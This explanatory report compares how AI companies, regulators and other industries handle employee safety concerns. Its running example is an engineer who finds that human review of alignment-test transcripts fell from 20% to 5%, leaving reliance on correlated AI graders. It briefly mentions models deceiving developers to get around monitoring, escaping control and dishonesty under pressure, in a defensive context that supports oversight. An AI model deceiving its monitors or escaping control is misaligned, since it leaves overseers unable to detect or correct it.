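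An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The Compliance team reviews it with experts in the subject. They may conclude that the right people have made or are making the decision, or they may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says the review is not a formal investigation. It tells the person who raised the concern when the review has ended but sets no deadline.

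AI dependence fits this second category because OpenAI's examples include gaps in alignment or launch processes and weaknesses in monitoring. The engineer wouldn't have to prove that anyone had broken a rule, and the policy forbids retaliation against someone who reasonably believes that a safety concern needs more attention.

A breach may also get the lighter treatment. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an AI safety concern, while a violation of its AI safety policies counts as misconduct only if it is intentional. If a team accidentally let human reading fall below a written minimum, the case could go to a review with no deadline. The engineer usually can't know whether a change was deliberate, but OpenAI invites reports from people who are unsure whether something is misconduct. The engineer could therefore describe the case as possibly both and let Compliance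 decide.

Even the faster procedure could be too slow for the sample case. If the engineer reported misconduct on February 22, the 30-day update could arrive as late as March 24, nine days after the release decision. The engineer should therefore ask for something Compliance can do at once, such as telling the people deciding on the release that the human share has fallen.

OpenAI recommends raising safety concerns through normal work channels first, because the people there know the context. But staff can go to Compliance at any time or use the Integrity Line, a 24-hour hotline introduced in April 2024. The hotline accepts anonymous reports, and Compliance can use it to send questions back without learning who made the report. This matters for technical concerns, because a reviewer will almost certainly want to ask how the person got their numbers.

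The Safety and Security Committee is at the top of this route. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and oversees safety and security across all of OpenAI. Zico Kolter chairs it. Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He would readily understand why two related graders might miss the same fault. He sits on the Foundation's board and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI and all model evaluations.

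An expert on the committee can help only if the concern reaches the committee. Under the policy, Compliance decides whether to pass it on, and staff have no stated right to require this. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October did write to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the board, but in an open letter after they had lost their jobs.

There is no separate route for a complaint about a senior person. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest and may notify the board's Audit Committee if an allegation is serious, but its policy does not name a director to receive complaints about the chief executive. The engineer could at least ask Compliance who will handle the report and whether that person answers to the executive it is about.

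### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division

Much less is public about the other companies. AIWI described OpenAI as the only AI company to have published its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic has since published its rules for reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, but Google DeepMind and Meta don't appear to have published their own policies. They may well have good internal channels that employees can look up, but outsiders can't assess them.

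In April 2026, Meta released a revised safety framework and a safety report on its model Muse Spark, as described in Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). An engineer there could check whether a team's grading of its tests matches what Meta wrote in these documents, then ask a manager or the legal department where to report a mismatch.

SpaceX's AI division, formerly the separate company xAI, has published a single sentence on the subject. Its safety framework allows employees to report concerns about nonadherence anonymously and with protection from retaliation (xAI, 2025). The framework also assigns people to reduce particular risks ("risk owners"), so an engineer could ask who owns the risk of a misleading test. The full whistleblowing policy was private in July 2025 and applied only to xAI employees, according to the company's answers to a Future of Life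 Institute survey. The published documents don't make clear whether the policy has covered SpaceX staff who work with the division since SpaceX absorbed xAI.

The framework's numerical limits could bring some cases of AI dependence within its scope. For example, the company may deploy a model only if it gives dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. If unreliable grading made a model look more honest than it was, the true rate might be above the limit. An engineer with evidence of this could report possible nonadherence, but one who only thought that people should check more of the grading would be disagreeing with the method.

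### How the published routes compare

"Unpublished" in the table means that the answer doesn't appear in the company's public documents on reporting.

| Question | Anthropic, policy breaches | OpenAI, misconduct | OpenAI, AI safety concerns | SpaceX's AI division | Google DeepMind and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report? | Staff | Staff, contractors and other service providers | Staff, contractors and other service providers | Employees | Unpublished |
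| Anonymously? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unpublished |
| On what? | Possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Breaches of law or company policy | Possible harm from OpenAI's technology | Nonadherence to the safety framework | Unpublished |
| Who looks into it? | The Responsible Scaling Officer deals with reports; another executive can also receive them | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations or a security team | Compliance, with subject experts | Unpublished | Unpublished |
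| By when? | "Promptly", with no number of days in the policy | Acknowledgment in 2 business days, update in 30 days, with exceptions | No deadline | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Does the person hear the result? | The policy makes no promise | Yes, within legal and privacy limits | Notice that the review has ended; outcome where appropriate | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| What if the accused is senior? | A board member also receives complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer | Conflict check; the Audit Committee may hear of it | No separate rule | Unpublished | Unpublished |
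| Does the engineer's case fit? | If the practice contradicts a risk report and Anthropic doesn't report the change | If someone intentionally broke a rule | Yes, even without a breach | If it affects a limit or promise in the framework | Unknown |

### Disagreeing with a permitted practice

If the company never wrote anything about how many transcripts people read, the engineer has to win an argument about safety. The best place to make that argument depends on the company.

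At Anthropic, staff can comment on the draft risk report, and the company asks them to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. Their feedback goes with the report to the executives who approve it, and then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. An engineer can therefore get an objection about the graders to all three without having to accuse anyone.

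This route has two drawbacks. The board and the trust normally see the feedback only after the executives have decided, and the policy does not specify whether they get each comment in full or a summary. The engineer can ask for the objection to be forwarded word for word. Anthropic gives the complete report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest of its regularly cleared staff, so colleagues can check whether the final text addresses the problem.

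The engineer can use the company's own reasoning to support the objection. In its February risk report, Anthropic called it very unlikely that AI sabotage would greatly raise the risk of a catastrophe if models can't do complex technical work reliably and people are heavily involved in reviewing what they do. It called this highly plausible if models routinely carry out significant technical work with very little human oversight, although the likelihood would also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. The engineer can ask which description now fits the alignment tests better. The report also has an appendix on why Anthropic trusts its automated evaluation and monitoring tools, so the engineer can respond to that argument directly.

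At OpenAI, the engineer should write the complaint around what Compliance reviews, which is whether the right people are deciding with enough information. If the Safety Advisory Group knew that people now read 5% and accepted it, Compliance can close a complaint that 5% is too low. Compliance would find it harder to close a complaint showing that the group had approved the last release believing people still read 20%, or that nobody had measured how often both graders miss the same fault.

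OpenAI also asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether the people behind it meant well, reasoned soundly and debated it properly. This is a fair request, and it may help the engineer discover that nobody made a decision. For example, the share that people read could have fallen because two readers moved to another team and nobody replaced them. In that case, the engineer can ask the company to make a decision.

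Where no formal route is public, an employee with a concern may simply write to someone powerful. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes messaging Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists, with concerns about the company's part in supplying the US Department of Homeland Security. Dean suggested emailing three leaders directly. The dispute was not about testing models, but it shows that an employee there could raise a concern with top leaders without a special channel. An email like this has no case number or deadline, so the sender has to set a date for following up.

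An engineer who loses the argument can still ask the company to file the objection with the release documents, where the next person to review the grading method will find it. The engineer can also ask the manager to agree on a condition for reopening the question. For example, the manager might keep human reading at 5% for now but promise to return it to 20% if an outside tester finds a fault that both graders passed. A manager who is confident in the graders gives up little by agreeing to this.

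## Telling whether an internal channel works

A written policy describes what a company promises to do with a report. An employee deciding whether to use the channel also needs to know what happened to earlier reports and to the people who made them. The table lists six things to check.

| What to check | Good sign | Bad sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | A steady flow, including small concerns | None for a year at a large company | A rise can mean more trouble or more trust |
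| Time to answer | Answers arrive before the decision they concern | Cases stay open until after the release | A quick acknowledgment isn't an answer |
| Share upheld | The company upholds some reports and gives reasons for rejecting others | It upholds almost none | If it upholds nearly all, staff may be reporting only what they can prove |
| Changes made | A test, rule or deadline changed | Upheld reports lead to nothing | The company may have planned the change anyway |
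| Reprisals | People who report stay and advance at about the usual rate | They leave or lose projects more often than colleagues | Numbers are small, and subtle reprisals leave no record |
| Awareness | Most staff can name the channel and know who reads the reports | Staff are afraid to ask about it | Finishing a training course doesn't prove that anyone trusts the channel |

AIWI wants AI companies to publish most of these figures, along with the share of reports made anonymously. If that share rises over time, staff may have become more afraid to give their names.

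The share of reports answered before the relevant decision would be a better measure than average response time, which means little without the release schedule. In the sample case, the engineer planned to go to Compliance on February 22, three weeks before the release decision. A company that averages 25 days would look prompt in an annual summary, but an answer that took 25 days would reach the engineer on March 19, four days after the decision.

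The share of concerns upheld is a reasonable measure for breaches but a poor one for disagreements about practices the rules allow. For disagreements, the company could instead count how often it gave a written reason and how often it changed the practice.

### Why zero reports is a bad sign

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and each has a 1% chance of noticing something worth reporting in a given year. If people report half of what they notice, the company should expect five reports, and the chance of getting none is about 0.7% (0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). If they are so wary that they report only one problem in 50, the chance of getting none is about 82%. Zero reports is therefore more than 100 times as likely when employees are that wary.

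This reasoning doesn't work for small groups. In a safety team of 40, the chance of no reports is 82% even if people report half of what they notice. A hotline can also get few reports because managers settle concerns early. The figure is most informative for a whole company over several years, alongside a survey that asks whether people had concerns they didn't report.

According to NAVEX Global (2018), a company that sells reporting systems, compliance officers said that many leadership teams had a "goal" of no reports. A company can reach that goal by not telling employees about the channel or by making them uncomfortable using it. In a 2014 survey by the law firm Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer, nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

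A board member could test the channel by having someone submit a realistic but invented concern through the hotline, much as the engineer proposed to test the graders with planted faults. The board member would then check how long the answer took, whether it dealt with the technical point, and whether anyone tried to find out who had sent the concern.

### Evidence from US companies

The best general evidence that heavy use of an internal channel is a good sign comes from accounting research. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. According to Fox's *Report on Whistleblower Reporting*, NAVEX supplied the records, which covered about 15 years. The records showed how much information each report contained, how extensively managers reviewed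 it, how long the review took and how it ended.

The researchers also looked at how actively employees used each company's system, using measures that included the number of reports and the information in them. Companies that received more reports had fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and the amounts involved were lower. In an earlier summary, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch compared such a company to a family whose teenager brings problems to the dinner table. In their view, more reports indicate that management is trying to deal with problems before they become lawsuits, not necessarily that the company has more problems.

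The study has important limits as evidence about AI safety. It found an association between heavier use of internal reporting and fewer lawsuits, but the companies with heavy use also tended to be older and more profitable. A well-run company might encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for separate reasons. All the companies used a reporting system from the same vendor, so the study compared heavier with lighter use and can't show whether having a channel is better than having none.

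The subject matter also differs, since the largest group of reports concerned human resources, such as complaints about how people treated each other at work. Managers usually know what to do about harassment or theft once they have the facts, but they may have all the facts about a pair of AI graders and still disagree about whether the graders are safe. A weak alignment test also might not lead to a lawsuit or a fine. The study therefore gives a board good reason to distrust a hotline that gets no reports, but it can't show that a busy one catches dangerous models.

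### How the US nuclear regulator handles dissent

David Robinson urged AI companies to learn from fields with a longer record of preventing disasters. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote when he left OpenAI, as Constantin reported. Two US systems, one in nuclear power and one in aviation, show how those lessons could apply to someone with a concern.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear plants. Its Differing Professional Opinion program is for people who think the agency has reached the wrong position. Under the version described by the NRC (2015), employees and contractors can use it to express a conscientious judgment that differs from an established staff view, an agency practice or a management decision. They don't have to allege that anyone broke a rule. The process works like this:

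1. The employee discusses the disagreement with a supervisor. The NRC expects such talks to happen regularly, including while colleagues are still drafting a document, and expects them to settle most disagreements.
2. If talking fails, the employee can go to other managers under an open-door policy. They can also file a formal objection. If the document is still a draft, this is called a non-concurrence. If the agency has already settled its position, it is a Differing Professional Opinion.
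3. For a Differing Professional Opinion, a senior manager appoints a panel to examine the issue.
4. The panel writes down its findings and conclusions in a report to a senior manager.
5. If the employee still disagrees with the outcome, they can appeal to a higher official.

A 2008 case shows the steps in practice. Someone objected to how the staff were closing a long-running safety issue, the risk that debris could block a reactor's emergency cooling after an accident. On November 4, Eric Leeds, the director of the office that regulates reactors, appointed three people to review the objection (Leeds, 2008, *Ad Hoc Review Panel*). By July 2009 the case was on appeal, and Leeds had sent a statement of views to the official above him. The NRC released the documents to the public in June 2010 (NRC, 2010).

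The panel heard the objection outside the normal chain of supervision, but it was not fully independent, because the head of the office being challenged had appointed it. The process was also slow. An AI company that took eight months to reach the appeal stage might release several models in the meantime.

A later dispute at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona shows why speed matters. One of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The license allowed the reactor to run for up to 10 days without one, and the owner asked to extend that limit to 21 days and then to 62. The agency agreed, and staff filed Differing Professional Opinions against the approvals. Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, criticized the agency's handling of the dispute under the subtitle "18 Reasons Why You Are Right, but Wrong". An objection to a 62-day extension can do little for that reactor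 if the review takes longer than 62 days, although it may affect the next request.

The NRC has repeatedly examined how well the program works. It says that in the early 2000s a review panel read the case files since 1994 and interviewed senior managers, people who had filed objections and members of the panels that had judged them. In another revision of the program, the NRC (2023) added a rapid resolution process and updated the time goals. The program still has problems, and improving it was on the agenda of a June 2025 workshop on the agency's culture, which the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) held with former commissioners, senior leaders and staff.

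### How aviation collects mistakes

The Aviation Safety Reporting System is for people who have seen or made a mistake. A crash near Washington, DC, in December 1974 showed the need for it. The crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Pilots at another airline had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. Their airline warned its own crews, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed. NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, started the reporting system in April 1976.

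1. A pilot, air traffic controller or other aviation worker sends a report to NASA. It doesn't go to their employer or the FAA.
2. NASA analyzes the report and removes the names of people and companies and anything else that could identify them.
3. NASA sends out alerts about hazards and publishes findings for the FAA, the industry and the public.
4. If the FAA separately finds out about a violation, the person can prove that they reported it and avoid the penalty.

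This protection applies only if the violation was unintentional and didn't involve a crime or an accident. According to NASA (2021), the person must have sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it. They lose the protection if the FAA has found them in violation in the previous five years, or if the event shows that they aren't competent to do the job.

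NASA's role gives people a reason to trust the system, because NASA doesn't punish pilots. The FAA funds most of the system, but NASA pays for the director in order to keep the system independent. In 2012, the director said the program had received a million reports in 36 years and had never violated a reporter's confidentiality, according to the NBAA (2012), a business aviation association. She also said the reports had led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from nonessential activities during critical stages of a flight.

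NASA (2017) describes the system as a way to detect weak signals and generate hypotheses, and states that it is not a whistleblowing or enforcement system. It doesn't settle disputes, so a pilot who thinks an airline's training is unsafe can describe the problem but won't get a ruling on whether the airline has to change the training.

### What AI companies could borrow

An AI company could copy the NRC's panel without a new law. In the engineer's case, it could appoint three people who understand alignment tests but don't work for the manager who runs the grading. They would answer in writing before the release decision, and the engineer could appeal to the board's safety committee. To avoid the weakness in the 2008 case, the board, rather than the executive responsible for the tests, could appoint the panel.

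The reporting routes that AI companies have published don't meet this standard. OpenAI's policy doesn't guarantee a panel or a deadline for safety concerns, and Anthropic's doesn't guarantee a reply to the person who made the report.

Limited immunity would solve a different problem, which is that people may hide their own accidental lapses to avoid punishment. For example, a colleague might have cut human reading to 5% to meet a deadline, without realizing that the company had promised 20% in a risk report. The company could agree not to punish an accidental lapse if the person reports it within 10 days, and exclude deliberate deception.

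A shared system like NASA's would also let one company learn from another's mistakes, but anonymity would be harder to protect. Thousands of pilots might have misread a clearance, while only a few people at a few companies may know how a frontier model's tests are graded. Removing names, as NASA does, would not be enough if the technical details revealed the source. The body running the system might have to combine several reports before publishing anything.

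The strongest objection to the comparison is that the science of AI is less settled. An NRC panel can work with decades of engineering data and a license that specifies 10 days with one generator. Nobody has established how many alignment transcripts people need to read, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that AI companies' safety thresholds are rarely numerical. A panel of AI experts might split over the engineer's complaint according to what each member already believed.

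This limits what a panel could decide, but the NRC's program exists for cases in which competent people disagree. Even without knowing the right percentage, a panel could notice that nobody has measured how often both graders miss the same fault, and it could order the trial with 200 planted faults. Aviation's system requires even less agreement, because it collects reports of problems before anyone knows how serious they are.

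A second difference, which may be harder to overcome, is that an AI company gains from releasing a model, while the NRC is a regulator and doesn't earn money when a reactor keeps running. The company's panel members would probably also own its stock. A company could reduce this conflict of interest by including an outside evaluator, provided the evaluator doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

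### How outsiders grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index grades nine AI companies and includes a separate analysis of their whistleblowing policies. The institute scored 29 features from 0 to 10, drawing on international standards and adding some items specific to AI. It used public documents and the companies' own answers to a survey, and gave 0 where it had no information. These were the scores for five of the companies:

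| Part of the policy | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels, access and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall average | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The four leading companies did fairly well on letting people report and on protecting them from retaliation. Their scores for investigation were mixed. OpenAI led in that category, mainly because it commits to deadlines for acknowledging a report and giving an update. Only Meta got any points for governance and quality checks, and only Google got any for letting a person appeal the result. Every company scored 0 for measuring whether its system works, for having an outsider certify it, and for watching for retaliation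 for at least a year after a case closes.

The averages are less precise than they look, so the difference between 5.4 and 5.7 is too small to guide a decision. OpenAI scored 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy lets Compliance send questions to an anonymous reporter through the hotline. It scored 10 for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, although its policy names no director to receive complaints about the chief executive. Google's high score comes largely from survey answers, because its full policy isn't public. The zeros for measurement, however, are consistent with the absence of published results.

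A panel of seven experts also graded each company's overall governance, including how it had treated people who objected. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The reviewers thought Meta's record was much worse than its policy, because the company had enforced an agreement that barred a former director from criticizing it. They found no publicly reported case of retaliation at Anthropic, which can mean that staff are content or that nobody has spoken publicly. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so the grades don't reflect the autumn's disputes.

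AIWI has concentrated on getting companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. It launched a campaign for this on July 30, 2025, with support from other whistleblowing and technology organizations (Whistleblowing International Network, *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies*, 2025). One company responded with a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which did not name the company.

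AIWI regards a public policy as the minimum. The next level is publishing results, such as how many reports a company received and what share of the people who made them later left the company. No frontier company appears to do this. Some companies in other industries do publish whistleblowing statistics, including 54% of the 70 Dutch firms in a 2024 study.

Publishing a policy also lets outsiders spot conflicts of interest. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticized OpenAI for running its channels through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a dispute went to court. A good lawyer may still investigate fairly, but an employee has reason to ask whether that lawyer is acting for the company.

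### What staff say

Little public evidence exists on whether AI employees trust these channels. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier companies, and a large share didn't know about their company's internal system or didn't understand it. In its anonymous survey, one person felt uncomfortable asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" for using official channels. A former insider said managers would automatically learn who had taken whistleblowing training.

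AIWI doesn't say on its campaign page how many people it interviewed, and people with a bad experience may be more willing to talk to a whistleblowing group, so the quotes can't establish how common distrust is. They do suggest a problem that a company could easily miss, because an employee who is afraid to ask about the channel won't appear in the company's statistics.

A larger anonymous survey may help. AIWI developed it with Coventry University for staff at six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It covers which concerns staff could raise, what stops them and how their company would judge the concern. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published it yet, and doesn't plan to rank the companies.

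A company could survey its own staff and publish the result. The Future of Life Institute's standard is that at least 70% of staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The company would need to report the result for safety staff separately, because the testing team could be afraid to raise concerns even if 90% of all employees agree. If a team has only 20 people, an outside organization should collect the answers so that managers can't work out who disagreed.

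AIWI also looked at six publicly named whistleblowers. It found that all six had tried internal channels before going outside, and that some change at the company followed in every case. These cases don't show that whistleblowing usually succeeds, because people whose complaints led nowhere are less likely to become known, and a change that follows a complaint may have had another cause.

### Two disputed dismissals at OpenAI

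Staff can stop trusting even a detailed policy if people who object later lose their jobs. Two cases at OpenAI have raised suspicions that the company punished people for objecting, although it denied this both times and neither case concerned AI dependence.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote an internal memo in 2023 warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. He later shared it with some board members. OpenAI fired him in 2024 over an alleged leak. In June of that year, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the alleged leak was a document about safety and security planning, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing what he considered sensitive. He also said that OpenAI had formally warned him for taking the memo to the board, and had told him that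 the memo was a reason for firing him instead of warning him again.

OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his departure. It also disputed his description of its security. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can have a real rule against sharing documents and still apply it more harshly to someone who has annoyed its leaders.

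Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica for adults. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, and the Wall Street Journal reported the dismissal in February. The company told her it was firing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false" in a statement quoted in The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*.

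Thubron (2026) reports in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* that OpenAI said the executive's dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised and that she had made valuable contributions. The company's advisory council on well-being and AI had also asked it to reconsider adult mode. The public evidence doesn't show whether the discrimination complaint was justified or whether her opposition affected how the company handled it.

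The order of events alone can't show whether a company retaliated. Victoria Woodall, a senior sales employee at Google in the UK, said the company had retaliated against her for reporting a manager, but a judge dismissed all three of her claims. To judge the OpenAI cases, an investigator would need to know whether the people who decided on each dismissal knew about the objection, when they first had evidence of misconduct, and how the company treated others who had done the same thing without objecting. The board could ask an outside lawyer to examine those questions and publish the conclusion without identifying the colleague who complained.

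The Aschenbrenner case gives the engineer a reason to keep the technical concern out of any dispute over documents. Sending transcripts to a friend at another lab for a second opinion could give the company a separate reason to dismiss the engineer, even if the advice was good. OpenAI also cited the handling of sensitive information when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

A company can check for reprisals by comparing people who reported concerns with similar colleagues who didn't. Suppose 10% of staff normally leave each year, and three of the 10 people who used the channel leave within a year of reporting. The probability of at least that many departures by chance alone is about 7%. If 12 of 40 left, that probability would be below 0.1%. Most safety teams are too small to produce 40 reports in a year, so the board would have to combine several years of cases. It would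 also have to check whether those who left had chosen to go.

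## Legal protection for reporting to a regulator

Someone who makes a legally protected report can sue over retaliation, but a court might not enforce a company's own promise not to retaliate. In California, whether the engineer's report is protected depends mostly on what the company has published. The law probably protects a report that the share of transcripts people read fell from 20% to 5% if the company's safety framework promises 20%, but probably not if the company never published a figure. The engineer should see a lawyer before reporting, because protection also depends on the engineer's job, where the engineer works and who receives the report.

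### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which the law calls large frontier developers, must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

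An employee should check whether the employer meets these definitions. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. Anthropic was in neither group but has written a compliance framework for the law.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe that their company broke a law and report it to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. SB 53 gives employees more violations to report, including a large developer's failure to follow its safety framework, a materially false statement about that framework, and failure to tell the state about a critical safety incident. Companies normally have 15 days to report such an incident,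 or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Only a "covered employee" is protected for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. SB 53 defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

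The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could limit it to the team that handles catastrophic risks. The engineer has a good claim if the job includes alignment tests. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, would have had a weaker claim.

Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code also requires the employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

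An incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. If a person directs the cyberattack, the risk doesn't count, however large it is.

A covered employee can report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, who runs a whistleblower hotline, or to a federal authority. The law doesn't define "federal authority", and the term may not include members of Congress. The employee can also report to someone with authority over them, or to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports from companies but isn't one of the listed recipients, so an employee who tells it about a danger that breaks no law isn't protected. Reporting a violation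 to the office is protected.

Large developers must run an internal channel where covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update anyone who reports every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. These duties are firmer than the companies' own published policies, but the updates may still come too late. If the engineer reported on February 22, the first update might not arrive until March 22, a week after the release decision.

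An employee can use this channel with only a good-faith belief, but is protected from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause for that belief. Someone who honestly reported a weak suspicion could therefore have no claim if the company identified and punished them. SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid a company from trying to identify who sent a report.

An employee who sues has to show that the report probably contributed to the reprisal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. In a dispute like those over the dismissals at OpenAI, the company would need strong evidence for its account if the employee had made a protected report.

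A judge can block a reprisal while the employee's case continues, and must consider whether the reprisal would discourage colleagues from reporting. Such an order doesn't stop the company from disciplining the employee for unrelated conduct, such as sending transcripts to a private email address. An employee who wins can recover damages and legal fees.

The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes, so the risk of a lawsuit probably deters retaliation more than the fine does.

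These sections don't protect contractors, although one who works full time for a single company might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. This is a serious omission because AI companies often hire contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations. SB 53 also doesn't mention former employees. Someone who loses a job over a report can sue, but someone who resigns before reporting has a much less certain claim.

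### Whether the engineer's report qualifies in California

Suppose the engineer works on alignment tests in San Francisco, and the company has published nothing about what share of transcripts people read. No California law sets a minimum, so lowering that share from 20% to 5% isn't a violation.

It probably isn't a catastrophic danger either. The engineer knows that a check has become weaker, but has no evidence that the model would help build a weapon or escape control. A lawyer could argue that alignment tests are one of the main defenses against losing control of a model, and that weakening them makes a disaster foreseeable. The engineer would need only reasonable cause to believe this, and would not have to be right. But the danger must also be "specific", and courts have had less than a year to interpret that word in this law.

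The table shows how one added fact could change the answer.

| Added fact | Does California law protect the report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The safety framework promises that people read 20% | Probably, for any employee | A large developer must follow its framework |
| A system card from after the change gives the figure as 20% | Probably, for any employee | The company may have made a materially false statement about managing catastrophic risk |
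| A risk report gave the figure as 20% before the change, and nobody has corrected it | Unclear | The statement was true when the company published it |
| Both graders pass most planted transcripts in which the model gives expert help with a biological weapon, and the company plans to release the model anyway | Probably, for a covered employee | The engineer can point to a specific danger of a kind the law lists |
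| A model deceived its monitors in real use, which showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the company didn't tell the state in time | Probably, for any employee | Failing to report a critical safety incident is a violation |
| The engineer is an independent contractor | Probably not, even if the framework promises 20% | The Labor Code covers employees |

The dates matter because SB 53 exempts a company's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances. Before going to the attorney general, the engineer should find out whether the company published the risk report cited in the February 8 email before or after the share fell. If the report came first, the engineer should check whether the safety framework also promises 20%.

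The company could also argue that the difference between 20% and 5% isn't material, because its graders read every transcript. The engineer could answer that, when bad transcripts are rare, people who read a random 5% are much less likely to see one than people who read 20%. Anyone who relied on the published figure would have thought the human check was much stronger than it was.

### The European Union and Britain

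The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws. From August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that act. Each member state applies the directive through its own law, so an engineer in Dublin and one in Munich have the same minimum rights but would sue under different statutes.

The directive covers contractors, former staff, job applicants and people who help someone report. Unlike SB 53, it also covers relatives who might suffer at work because of the report. The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and concerned a breach, so an honest mistake doesn't remove the protection. A breach can be an unlawful act or one that defeats the purpose of the rules. If an employer takes action against someone who has reported, it has to prove that it had a good reason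 other than the report.

Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and another three months to explain what they have done or plan to do. A worker can also report directly to a national authority, which must acknowledge the report within seven days and normally has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. If an authority received the engineer's report on February 22, it could take until late May to give feedback, about ten weeks after the release decision.

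The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and in any official EU language, and the office can send follow-up questions through it. The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who report to an EU body on the same terms as those who report to a national authority.

When the company has published no figure, EU law is more promising for the engineer than California law. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art. The engineer could argue that a test doesn't meet this standard if two related models grade it and nobody has measured how often both miss the same fault.

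The company could reply that other developers also rely on AI graders and that people at Anthropic may read an even smaller share. The AI Office might well agree, but the law would still protect the engineer if the engineer's belief was reasonable. The lack of any measurement is therefore a better basis for the report than the percentage. The engineer's case would be much stronger if the company had given the AI Office a false figure.

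The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers reports of dangers that break no law. The code lists several signs of a healthy risk culture, including that a company doesn't retaliate against workers who tell authorities about systemic risks. Employees may not be able to enforce this in court, though.

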